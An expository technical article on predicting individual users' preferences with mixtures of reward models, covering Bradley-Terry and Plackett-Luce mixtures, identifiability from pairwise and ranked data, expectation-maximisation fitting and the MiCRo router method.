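# Predicting labels and rewards for new users and domains with mixtures learned from known ones

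## The problem and the prediction formula

A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's replies, giving higher scores to the ones people prefer. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better one. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who mark the comparisons are mostly not the people who later use the chatbot, and the two groups may want different things.

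One family of methods predicts a new user's choices from a handful of typical patterns of preference, which the developer learns from other people's recorded choices. The method estimates how probable each pattern is for the new user, then averages the patterns' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows why this might be needed with the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular reply about healing taking time. Suppose a reward model has learned from raters in both groups, and someone who has never rated anything sends the same sentence. Nothing in the sentence indicates which reply this person would prefer. Such splits are common. In the same work, 15,000 people in five countries each chose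 among four replies to 20 everyday prompts. The average person in each country was close to the middle between secular and traditional values, but a substantial share of people were clearly on one side or the other.

An example's *source* is the user, group or domain it came from. A *component* is one of K latent types, each with its own predictor of labels or rewards. The types are latent because the data doesn't record them, so the model has to infer them. A component may coincide with one group of raters or span several.

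The problem also arises in medicine. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model from another hospital with a different mix of patients. Here the sources are hospitals, the components are subgroups of patients, and the label is a disease.

### From rewards to probabilities

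Comparisons give no scores, only winners, so a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, a) is the reward of reply a to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

$$p(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Fitting r means choosing it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, does this by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over pairs.

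This rule uses the same r for every person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that the fitted probability therefore represents the population's average opinion and omits the variation around it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers, perhaps 80% of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant. Hidden context can also come from the instructions to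 the raters. Anthropic's public preference data combine comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness, and when a model is trained on the pooled set, its input does not include the criterion used for each comparison.

### The formula and its assumption

Let y be the label to predict (here, which reply wins), x the input (the prompt and both replies), k the unknown component, and e whatever is known of the new source. The rules of probability allow one to bring in k by summing over it, and then to split the joint probability in two:

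$$p(y \mid x, e) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y, k \mid x, e) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x, e)\, p(y \mid x, k, e).$$

So far this holds for any data whatever. It is also useless, because the last factor still depends on the new source, for which no predictor exists. The method needs one assumption: e matters only through k. Once the type is known, nothing else about the newcomer changes the prediction, so p(y | x, k, e) = p(y | x, k), and

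$$p(y \mid x, e) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x, e)\, p(y \mid x, k).$$

The factors p(k | x, e) are the *mixture weights*, which sum to one. Averaging over the unknown component with these weights is called *marginalising*. When the components are Bradley-Terry models, each has its own reward function r_k, and the second factor becomes σ(r_k(x,a) − r_k(x,b)). *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with weights that depend on the prompt. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives a simpler version, the *static mixture*, in which the weights are the same for every input and user.

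For hospitals, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state the assumption as a *latent shift*, in which the subgroups are more or less common in the new hospital but everything within each subgroup behaves as before. They can therefore take the predictor for each subgroup from the old hospital and use it unchanged in the new one. The assumption can fail because the newcomer belongs to a type that no source contained, or because members of a known type behave differently in the new place. For example, religious users in one country may want a reply that religious users elsewhere would find presumptuous. Better weights cannot fix either failure, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest component predictions. For example, if the components predict 0.2 and 0.9, no weights will produce 0.95.

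The weights can express either uncertainty about which single type a person belongs to or the proportions of types in a person who is a blend. Gopalan, Maillard and Zaki (2016), in *Low-rank Bandits with Latent Mixtures*, use the second meaning when they mention a smart-TV account shared by several members of a household. The two meanings give the same result for a single prediction, but the difference matters as data accumulate, because uncertainty about a fixed type shrinks towards zero and the proportions of a blend do not.

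### What can be known about the newcomer

The formula does not specify e, and the methods differ mainly in what they use for it. The simplest option is to use nothing beyond the input x. A network called a *router* then computes the weights from x, as in the work of Shen and colleagues. A prompt can carry some information about the user, for example when someone writing about a loss mentions their parish, but two people who send the same prompt get the same weights.

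Unlabelled examples from the new domain provide more information about the weights. The second hospital has patient records before it has any confirmed diagnoses, and it can use them to estimate how common each subgroup is among its patients. These estimates help set the weights for the hospital as a whole, but they inform an individual patient's weights only because the patient belongs to that hospital.

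The most informative option, and the hardest to obtain, is a few labels from the new source, such as comparisons made by the new user. Using these labels to set the weights is called *adaptation*. Such labels are inherently scarce. *PerSPL* (2026) contrasts a population model, which can pool everyone's judgements, with a personalised one, which depends on a single user's limited feedback. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn more from each answer by choosing questions carefully and using correlations between preferences across the population. For example, people who want detailed explanations often value worked examples too, so an answer about one preference helps predict the other.

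### A worked example

Take two types of user, A and B, who make up 70% and 30% of the population. Each type has its own Bradley-Terry scores, the set-up that *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) analyses. For one prompt with two replies, type A prefers reply 1 with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2. A newcomer arrives, and nothing is known about them. Marginalising gives

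0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The best policy is to choose reply 1 every time, which is right for 69% of newcomers. If the type were known, one would choose reply 1 for A and reply 2 for B, and be right in

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

of cases. The whole gain of 18 points comes from type B, whose members now get the reply they prefer 80% of the time instead of 20%. The remaining 13% of errors come from variation within the types, which knowing the type does not remove.

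Barreto and colleagues describe the general case as a game. A player picks one of two replies, a user is drawn at random, and the player scores if the user prefers that reply. If z is the probability that the user prefers reply 1, a player who must choose before seeing the user can expect at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who chooses after seeing the user can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)]. This is never smaller, because for each user the informed choice is at least as good as any fixed one.

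The two sides can be equal, though. If type B prefers reply 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the types still differ, but both favour reply 1, and the player is right 81% of the time with or without knowing the type. Knowing the user's type improves the choice only where types disagree about which reply is better. Where they favour the same reply with different strengths, knowing the type changes only the predicted probability.

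Partial knowledge of a newcomer's type changes the chosen reply only if it moves the weights past a similar threshold. In the original example, a weight of w on type A gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.7w for reply 1, which is above one half when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Evidence that lowers the weight on A from 0.70 to 0.50 lowers the prediction from 0.69 to 0.55, so the newcomer still gets reply 1.

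### What marginalising alone can gain

When e is empty, the sum on the right of the formula is p(y | x), the share of the population that would give label y to input x, so every newcomer with the same input gets the same prediction. An ordinary population model can learn that share directly. In the example, a single reward function with a difference of 0.80 between the replies also predicts 0.69. A mixture with no information about the user can therefore at best match a well-fitted population model.

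Even a well-fitted single Bradley-Terry reward cannot reproduce every pattern of population shares. Suppose we add a third reply, and each type prefers reply 2 to reply 3 with the same probability that it prefers reply 1 to reply 2, which is 0.9 for type A and 0.2 for type B. In the population, reply 1 then beats reply 2 in 69% of comparisons, reply 2 beats reply 3 in 69%, and reply 1 beats reply 3 in 71%. A single reward that matches the first two figures must add the two reward differences, so it predicts 83% for the third. A static mixture predicts all three correctly, as would a population model that takes both replies as input together and does not have to score each one separately.

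In a related result, Shen and colleagues prove that however flexible the reward function, the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound that rises with the variance between the groups' preference probabilities. Using a mixture does not by itself guarantee a lower loss. In the two-reply example, the best possible log loss is 0.62 without the type and 0.38 with it, and a mixture with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 still has a loss of 0.62. The higher loss comes from not knowing the type, not from the Bradley-Terry form, so a mixture can only do better by inferring the weights.

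The possible gain on real data is uncertain. The InstructGPT researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on raters from the training groups. A shared reward evidently generalizes well to new raters of that kind, but the comparison does not measure how much knowing the rater would have improved accuracy.

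Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured something closer to that, using the Community Alignment preference data released by Zhang and colleagues. On 60 unseen users, a shared reward beat the pretrained reward model they started from by 2.9 percentage points, about the same margin as on the users it had learned from. Adding a personal correction learned from five comparisons per user lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using up to 50 comparisons never improved it. On artificial raters designed to disagree, one shared reward reached 52% accuracy and each rater's own reward reached 91%, so their method would have detected strong disagreement of this form. They do not claim to have ruled out weaker preferences, or preferences that the data encode differently. Their method also gave each user continuous weights, positive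 or negative, whereas a mixture has types.

### Origins in rating models

The formula is older than reward models. It comes from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from other people's ratings. In *Latent Class Models for Collaborative Filtering*, Hofmann and Puzicha (1999) modelled each person's preferences as a weighted average of a few preference factors and tested the idea on a large film dataset.

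Their "aspect model" stores a separate set of weights for every user in the training data, so it has no weights for a new user and no principled way to compute them. *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering* (Marlin, 2003) starts from this defect and treats the weights as a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. The draw can then be estimated for anybody who has rated a few films. The predicted probability of a rating is the sum, over "attitudes", of the attitude's estimated weight times the probability of that rating under the attitude. This is the formula above, with the new user's earlier ratings as e.

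The usual test hid one rating from each training user and predicted it from the rest. Marlin also introduced a test he called strong generalisation, which fits the model on one set of people, then hides and predicts ratings from entirely different people. He trained on 30,000 users and tested on 5,000 others in the EachMovie data, and used 5,000 and 1,000 in the smaller MovieLens set. His model had the lowest error on the new users in both datasets, but the aspect model could not be tested this way. Marlin kept only people with at least 20 ratings, far more than most chatbot users will ever supply.

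Later work extended the types from ratings to comparisons. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), users of the same type share a Bradley-Terry score for each item, but new items have no score. Shen and colleagues instead give each type a reward function that takes the prompt and the reply as input, so it can also score text that nobody has rated.

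## Which training data lets the components be recovered

The worked example took the two types and their probabilities as known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from recorded choices, and some kinds of data can't determine them no matter how many choices are recorded. Components are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would leave only one possible set of components and probabilities. Sets that differ only in how the components are numbered count as the same, because they make the same predictions.

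### Two populations with the same short rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. Half of a population ranks four replies A-B-C-D, and the other half ranks them B-A-D-C. In a second population, half rank them A-B-D-C and half B-A-C-D. Suppose each person ranks only three of the replies. For A, B and C, both populations give half A-B-C and half B-A-C. For A, C and D, both give half A-C-D and half A-D-C. The other two sets of three also match, as do all the pairs, so no amount of this data can distinguish the populations, although a single ranking of all four replies would.

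In both populations, people disagree about whether A is better than B and whether C is better than D. In the first population, those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Any set of three of these replies contains only one of the disputed pairs, so it can't show whether people who prefer A to B prefer C or D.

The difference between the two populations matters for a newcomer only once something is known about them. Before that, both populations give a probability of one half that the newcomer prefers C to D, so fitting the wrong one does no harm. If the newcomer has already chosen A over B, the two populations give opposite predictions, and a developer who has fitted the wrong one will always predict incorrectly. A model with unidentifiable components can therefore predict average preferences correctly and still fail to adapt to new users.

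### How long the rankings must be

The usual model for rankings of more than two replies is the Plackett-Luce model. A person picks the best reply from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{e^{r(y_t)} + e^{r(y_{t+1})} + \dots + e^{r(y_m)}}.$$

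When rankings contain only two replies, the Plackett-Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model. Li and colleagues state that a mixture of K Plackett-Luce models is not identifiable when the rankings contain 2K − 1 or fewer replies. So two components would need rankings of at least four replies, three would need at least six, and four would need at least eight.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves this result. The proof uses 2K components, each of which gives one special reply its own score and all the other replies an equal score. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of the special reply, so m numbers describe each component. When m is smaller than 2K, the 2K lists of numbers are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with positive and negative coefficients, adds up to zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side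 gives two different mixtures that give every ranking the same probability.

The proof shows that some mixtures are unrecoverable, not that most are. Zhao and colleagues also prove that with m ≥ 6 replies, almost every mixture of up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! components is identifiable. That allows 2 components for six replies, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. This property is called *generic* identifiability, and it means that parameters drawn at random have probability zero of hitting an exception. Zhao and colleagues point to a study that found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five candidates. Five is too few for either guarantee, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

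Pairwise data follow the same pattern. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the negative result to short rankings of items drawn from a larger set, so pairs cannot identify even two components in every case. Yet *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* proves that anonymous pairs generically identify two Bradley-Terry components once there are at least five items. Four items are too few because they give six pairwise probabilities, but the model has seven unknowns: three free scores for each component and one weight. Five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, and the proof of uniqueness needs algebraic geometry.

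That theorem assumes the probabilities are known exactly. Their exact values distinguish one mixture from another, as in the earlier three-reply example. Recovery from anonymous pairs therefore depends on estimating the probabilities accurately and on people following the Bradley-Terry rule.

### The simulation with pairs

Li and colleagues tested the limit on artificial data. Each reply was a list of K whole numbers, and type c ranked replies by the c-th number, without error. They trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight replies from two, three or four types, and measured how often it assigned a held-out ranking to the right type. When each ranking compared only two replies and there were three or four types, accuracy was close to guessing even after training on 100,000 rankings, but it rose with longer rankings.

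The measure exaggerates the benefit of longer rankings, because a longer ranking is easier to assign to a type. A single comparison has only two possible outcomes, so it can't single out one type in four. If the types' numbers are independent, a model that knew the types perfectly would assign 58% of single comparisons correctly with three types and 47% with four, against 33% and 25% for guessing. With rankings of four replies and four types, the same model would reach 94%. The model trained on pairs clearly fell short of what was possible, but the simulation doesn't show whether this was because the pairs didn't determine the answer or because the fitting procedure failed to find it.

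Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had more success with pairs. They fitted Bradley-Terry mixtures to language models' choices among 50 fixed items, after first checking the method on artificial data generated by the same kind of mixture. On the artificial data, it recovered up to four components faithfully but did worse with five. The artificial choosers were noisy, so the probability of each choice reflected the strength of the preference. Li and colleagues' types never erred, so their choices lacked that information. Pairs can evidently be enough to recover more than two components under favourable conditions, including a model of the right form and many comparisons of the same items.

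### Adding generated replies

Li and colleagues address this by lengthening the rankings without asking people to rank more replies. For each prompt, a base language model writes additional replies, which the method places below all the human-ranked ones, in no particular order among themselves. The additional replies then appear in every denominator of the Plackett-Luce formula. The assumption that they rank lowest is only approximately true. When Li and colleagues scored generated replies with models trained on each rating criterion, over 81% fell below the existing replies and none reached the top two places.

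They also prove that the longer rankings make the mixture identifiable if there are at least K added replies and their scores are distinct. But the proof uses the probability that an added reply comes first, and the augmented data contain no such rankings because the method puts every added reply last. The added replies also depend only on the prompt, so they carry no information about how raters differ. Any benefit must come from another source, such as the extra training signal that curated replies are better than generated ones.

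The reported gains are nonetheless large. In the UltraFeedback dataset, each ranking of four replies follows one of four criteria, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, which serve as the types. The method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, while the best of three Bradley-Terry mixtures reached 27.2%, barely above guessing. Within each component, it ordered 75.0% of reply pairs correctly. Five earlier methods averaged 59.8%, and the best of them, a single model trained on whole rankings, reached 63.3%. Li and colleagues report improvements of 43.7% and 15.2% over two datasets, but these figures match the percentage-point differences on UltraFeedback alone.

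Removing one part of the method at a time is more informative. Without the generated replies, accuracy on pairs fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. With one component instead of four, it fell to 65.5%. Most of the advantage over earlier methods therefore remains without the added replies, even though the rankings then contain four replies and the bound requires eight for four components. This would be expected if the bound describes exceptional cases.

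On the other dataset, Persona, the method assigned 57.1% of single comparisons to the correct one of 12 demographic profiles. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so if all the profiles had judged the same pairs equally often, the method could have assigned at most two in twelve correctly, or about 17%. Something besides the choice, such as a difference in the texts that each profile judged, must explain the higher accuracy.

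### One reward function over many prompts

A reward model is usually trained on many prompts with a few replies each, and one network scores them all. The bound on ranking length applies to the scores of a fixed set of replies, and Li and colleagues say they do not analyse the network's parameters. So the bound doesn't apply directly to reward models, but the ambiguity behind it can still arise.

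In the four-reply example, let A and B be two replies to one prompt, and C and D two replies to another. Each person answers only one prompt, anonymously. Choices split evenly on both prompts, and we can't tell from the data whether the people who chose A would have chosen C or D. A network flexible enough to score each prompt independently could assign either half to either component on every prompt. With two equal groups and 100 prompts, 2⁹⁹ arrangements fit equally well. Sharing the reward function across prompts helps only to the extent that it rules out some of these arrangements. For example, if the reward can depend only on length, the people who prefer the long reply to one prompt must also prefer the long reply to the next.

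Even such a restricted reward leaves some cases open. Suppose that 70% of people have a reward r and the other 30% have exactly the opposite reward, −r. If t is the difference in r between two replies, the share who prefer the reply with the higher r is

$$0.7\,\sigma(t) + 0.3\,\sigma(-t) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(t).$$

Now suppose that 40% have the reward r and 60% are indifferent and choose at random. The share is 0.4σ(t) + 0.6 × 0.5, the same as before. The two populations produce the same share for every pair of replies to every prompt, so more prompts do not help distinguish them. The difference matters because a chatbot that follows r harms nobody if the 60% are indifferent, but gives 30% of users the reply they like less in the population with opposed tastes. Exact opposition is one of the exceptions that generic identifiability allows. Near-opposition, as between people who want brief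 answers and people who want long ones, is more plausible, and separating it from indifference would take a great deal of anonymous data.

### What anonymous choices leave out

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons do not determine which of two replies has the higher average reward across user types. For example, if 70% of people prefer reply 1 with probability 0.75 and 30% prefer it with probability 0.02, reply 1 wins 53% of comparisons. But reply 2 has the higher average reward, because the minority's preference is much stronger. If everyone instead preferred reply 1 with probability 0.53, the comparisons would look the same, but reply 1 would have the higher average reward.

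They also show that the variance of the reward difference across people cannot be estimated consistently without information about the annotators. This result covers M-estimators, which choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data and include maximum likelihood and most practical training. A developer who has only anonymous pairs therefore can't reliably measure how much people differ, let alone sort them into types. This limit does not apply to the theorem on two Bradley-Terry components, which assumes exactly two types and at least five shared items. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion and recommends ternary or otherwise richer feedback.

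Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give three possible explanations for an even split on a single question. Everyone might be wavering, half might firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or nobody might have a preference and the form might have forced a choice. Anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference on the question, so they are compatible with all three explanations and with many blends of them.

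### Several labels from one person

Recording which labels came from the same person removes much of the ambiguity. In the four-reply example, having each person choose once between A and B and once between C and D would be enough to tell the populations apart.

In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer reply 1 with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2. Two people picked at random give different answers 43% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 22% of the time, if the two answers are independent given the person's type. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap, here 21 points, is half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average answer when the two replies count as +1 and −1. If everyone preferred reply 1 with probability 0.69, both figures would be 43% and the gap would be zero.

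Shirali and colleagues use the same idea without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a network on pairs of different comparisons made by the same person to predict how likely that person is to make both choices, then give it the same comparison in both places. In the worked example, the network should return 0.579 for choosing reply 1 twice, while the probability that two unrelated people both choose it is 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.476. The difference of 0.103 is the variance of the preference probability across people, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance of rewards. The estimate depends on the network generalising from pairs of different comparisons to a comparison paired with itself.

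Two labels per person measure disagreement but do not fully determine the components. Take two types with shares π and 1 − π, and let Δ_q be the difference between their probabilities of choosing the first reply to question q. The covariance between one person's answers to questions q and s is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_q\,\Delta_s.$$

An uneven split between types with large differences in their answers can give the same covariance as an even split with smaller differences. Pairs of answers therefore show which questions divide the same people, but not how big the groups are. Three answers per person add a third-order term, π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)Δ_qΔ_sΔ_u, which determines the group share π when all three questions divide the types. The earlier methods that *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* reviews also rely on groups of comparisons from the same type, and one of them needs at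 least three comparisons per group.

An option to abstain reveals the share of people who have no preference between the replies. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats cannot reveal this share and that abstentions cannot reveal persistent disagreement, so a developer who wants to measure both needs both kinds of data. Their tests use only artificial data built from the proofs. In these tests, with 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with an abstain option per question, a simple rule could tell whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. Their guaranteed sample sizes are far larger. For placing both quantities on the correct side of a threshold 0.1 away with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 15,000 repeated pairs on one question. Few chatbot prompts will get that many, so in practice a model has to pool evidence across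 questions, as Shirali and colleagues' network does.

### How many people, and how many labels from each

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. Barreto and colleagues ask how far a finite sample of people can mislead. They suppose that m raters, drawn at random from the population, each label n comparisons (m here counts people, not replies). Let L be a predictor's expected loss over the whole population and L̂ its average loss on the sample, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let W be the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and B the variance between people in their average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

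$$|L - \hat L| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Increasing the number of labels per rater, n, shrinks only the term W/n. If the number of raters, m, is fixed, the bound approaches a positive value as n grows, because the labels still come from the same raters. As m grows, the bound goes to zero at a rate of 1/√m, even with one label per rater. For example, if W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and the confidence level is 95%, the bound is 0.047 with 100 raters and 10 labels each. Unlimited labels from the same raters lower it only to 0.042, while spreading the original 1,000 labels over 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.020.

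This formula applies to a predictor chosen in advance. For a predictor fitted to the sample, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound that also grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable predictors in the class. Adding raters also reduces that error.

Collecting one label per rater is a poor way to learn components, even though it makes the bound smallest for a fixed budget. The bound measures how well the loss on the sample reflects the loss on the population. It does not measure whether the data contain enough information to find a good predictor. With one label per rater in a large population, almost nobody appears twice, so the data are effectively anonymous. Adaptation as Barreto and colleagues describe it requires several labels from each person, because the model has to fit some of a person's choices before it predicts another.

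### What to collect

The easiest improvement is to store a rater identifier with every label. It needn't reveal who the person is, and the collection system usually has it already. Without it, labels from the same person can't be linked to learn which preferences go together.

The budget should then go to many raters with a modest number of labels each. The two-type calculation suggests a minimum of three labels per rater, and training a model to adapt from, say, ten choices takes at least eleven from each person. The survey by Zhang and colleagues roughly fits this description, with 20 choices from each of its many raters. The raters also have to come from the population the model will serve, because the bound assumes random sampling from it.

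Repeated questions and an abstain option are needed in only a small part of the data, where they show whether there is lasting disagreement to model. The repeats should be some time apart because the calculation treats a person's two answers as independent given their type, and a rater who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

Longer rankings are most useful where identifiers are missing, because a ranking of four replies contains six comparisons that certainly come from one person. But all six concern the same prompt. Someone's ranking of four replies about grief doesn't help predict which answer they would want to a question about money, unless the reward function relates the two prompts or an identifier links that person's choices on both.

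## Fitting a set of components from known users and domains

After collecting comparisons from many people or domains, a developer turns them into K predictors. The simplest way is to train one predictor for each known source, which suits a few sources with plenty of data each, such as five countries or two hospitals. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes this approach for groups whose members are known, with a Bradley-Terry reward fitted only to each group's own comparisons. Separate fitting ignores what the groups have in common, so the paper proposes training one feature extractor on all groups and giving each group a linear reward on those features.

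One predictor per source works badly when the sources are individual raters. Twenty choices from one rater are far too few to train a reward model, and it would be hard to choose among thousands of components for a new user. A developer with many raters and a few labels from each can instead look for clusters of raters, usually with expectation-maximisation. The developer can also train the components together with a router that computes their weights from the prompt. This needs no rater identifiers, and it makes sense when the prompt contains information about what its writer wants.

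### One round of expectation-maximisation

We can use expectation-maximisation (EM) to fit the components when we don't know each rater's type. EM starts from a guess at the components, then alternates between using the components to work out each rater's probable type and using those probable types to refit the components.

The first calculation, the E-step, gives each case e a *responsibility* for each component k, which is the probability that the case came from k under the current guess:

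$$\tau_{ek} = \frac{\pi_k\, P(\text{labels of } e \mid k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, P(\text{labels of } e \mid j)}.$$

Here π_k is the component's overall weight. The M-step then refits each component to all the data, weighting each case by that component's responsibility for it. In the notation of *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model*, it maximises the sum of τ_ek log P(labels of e | k) over all cases and components. The new π_k is component k's average responsibility across all cases.

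Suppose four users each compare a long reply with a short one on four prompts, and choose the long reply 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Each component has one number to fit, the reward of the long reply minus that of the short one. This number starts at +0.41 for component 1 and −0.41 for component 2, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that a user chooses the long reply. Both components start with weight 0.5.

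We first treat each label as a separate case, ignoring who made it. A choice of the long reply has responsibility 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6 for component 1, and a choice of the short reply has 0.4. There are eight choices of each kind, so component 1 receives 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 long choices and 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 short ones. Its new probability of choosing the long reply is 4.8/8 = 0.6, unchanged. Component 2 stays at 0.4 for the same reason, and further rounds change nothing. The components are not identifiable from these anonymous choices, because any two equally weighted probabilities that average 0.5 fit single labels equally well.

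We now treat each user as one case. The first user's four long choices have probability 0.6⁴ = 0.130 under component 1 and 0.4⁴ = 0.026 under component 2, so component 1's responsibility for this user is 0.130/(0.130 + 0.026) = 0.835. We calculate the other users' responsibilities in the same way.

| User | Long replies chosen | Responsibility of component 1, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
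| 1 | 4 of 4 | 0.835 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.692 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.308 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.165 | 0.024 |

In the first M-step, component 1 receives 4 × 0.835 + 3 × 0.692 + 1 × 0.308 = 5.72 long choices out of a weighted total of 8. Its probability of a long choice rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and component 2's falls to 0.28. The second round gives 0.83 and 0.17, and after a few more the values settle at 0.87 and 0.13. The sixteen labels are the same as before, so the components separate only because the fit now uses information about who made each label.

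*Modeling Preferences* (2023) pools each judge's rankings and ratings in this way. It also puts a prior on the weights, which in effect adds γ − 1 imaginary judges to every component. If γ is above 1, a small component can't lose all its weight.

With a neural reward model, the M-step has no closed-form solution, so the developer takes gradient steps on the Bradley-Terry loss, with the responsibilities as example weights. A round of exact EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. If both components start identical, every responsibility is 0.5 and they never separate. Developers therefore usually run EM from several different starting points.

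Some methods assign each user entirely to the most probable component. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses EM to fit a mixture of reward models to clusters of users, and the comparison of methods by Shen and colleagues classifies it as hard clustering. In the example, hard assignment would put the first two users in component 1 and move that component's probability to 7/8 in one step. This is quick, but it treats the second user as certain to belong to component 1 when the probability of that was only 0.69.

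*Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) clusters users before fitting one Bradley-Terry model per group, and reports that this compares favourably with EM. For a fixed list of items, *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* proves that a clustering algorithm estimates most users' scores accurately from about r × max(m, n) comparisons per cluster, ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the number of types, m the number of items and n the number of users. If there are more users than items and the types are equally common, that is about r² comparisons per user, a number that barely grows as users are added.

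### MiCRo: components and router trained together

MiCRo, for which Shen and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award at the EMNLP 2025 conference, is an example of a mixture with a router. It starts from an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays frozen. On top of it are K linear "heads", each of which computes one component's reward r_k from the frozen model's features. A small network with one hidden layer, the router f, turns the prompt x into K weights. For n comparisons in which reply a beat reply b, training minimises

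$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,a_i)-r_k(x_i,b_i)\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\log f_k(x_i).$$

The left-hand term is the negative log likelihood of the mixture. Its gradient weights each head by the same responsibility that the E-step computes, so gradient descent combines the two steps that EM alternates between. But this term treats each comparison as a separate case, as in the version of the example that got stuck. Any link between comparisons can come only from the prompts and the shared features.

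The other term is a regulariser that stops one component from dominating. It is lowest when all the weights are equal, and its coefficient, α = 0.5, makes it a strong penalty. With ten heads, moving from equal weights to a single head adds 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15 to the loss per example, while guessing at random adds only 0.69 through the likelihood term. The penalty also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose two heads predict 0.9 and 0.2, and it is certain from a prompt's wording that the 0.9 type wrote it. With the heads held fixed, the lowest loss puts a weight of only 0.77 on the correct head and predicts 0.74. Penalising the average weights across prompts instead would prevent dominance without discouraging confidence where the prompt justifies it.

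Two of the training sets have several labels for the same pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, people rated replies on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other set, RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal). Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each attribute into comparisons and mixed them without the attribute names, so the types that the heads should recover are rating criteria, not groups of people.

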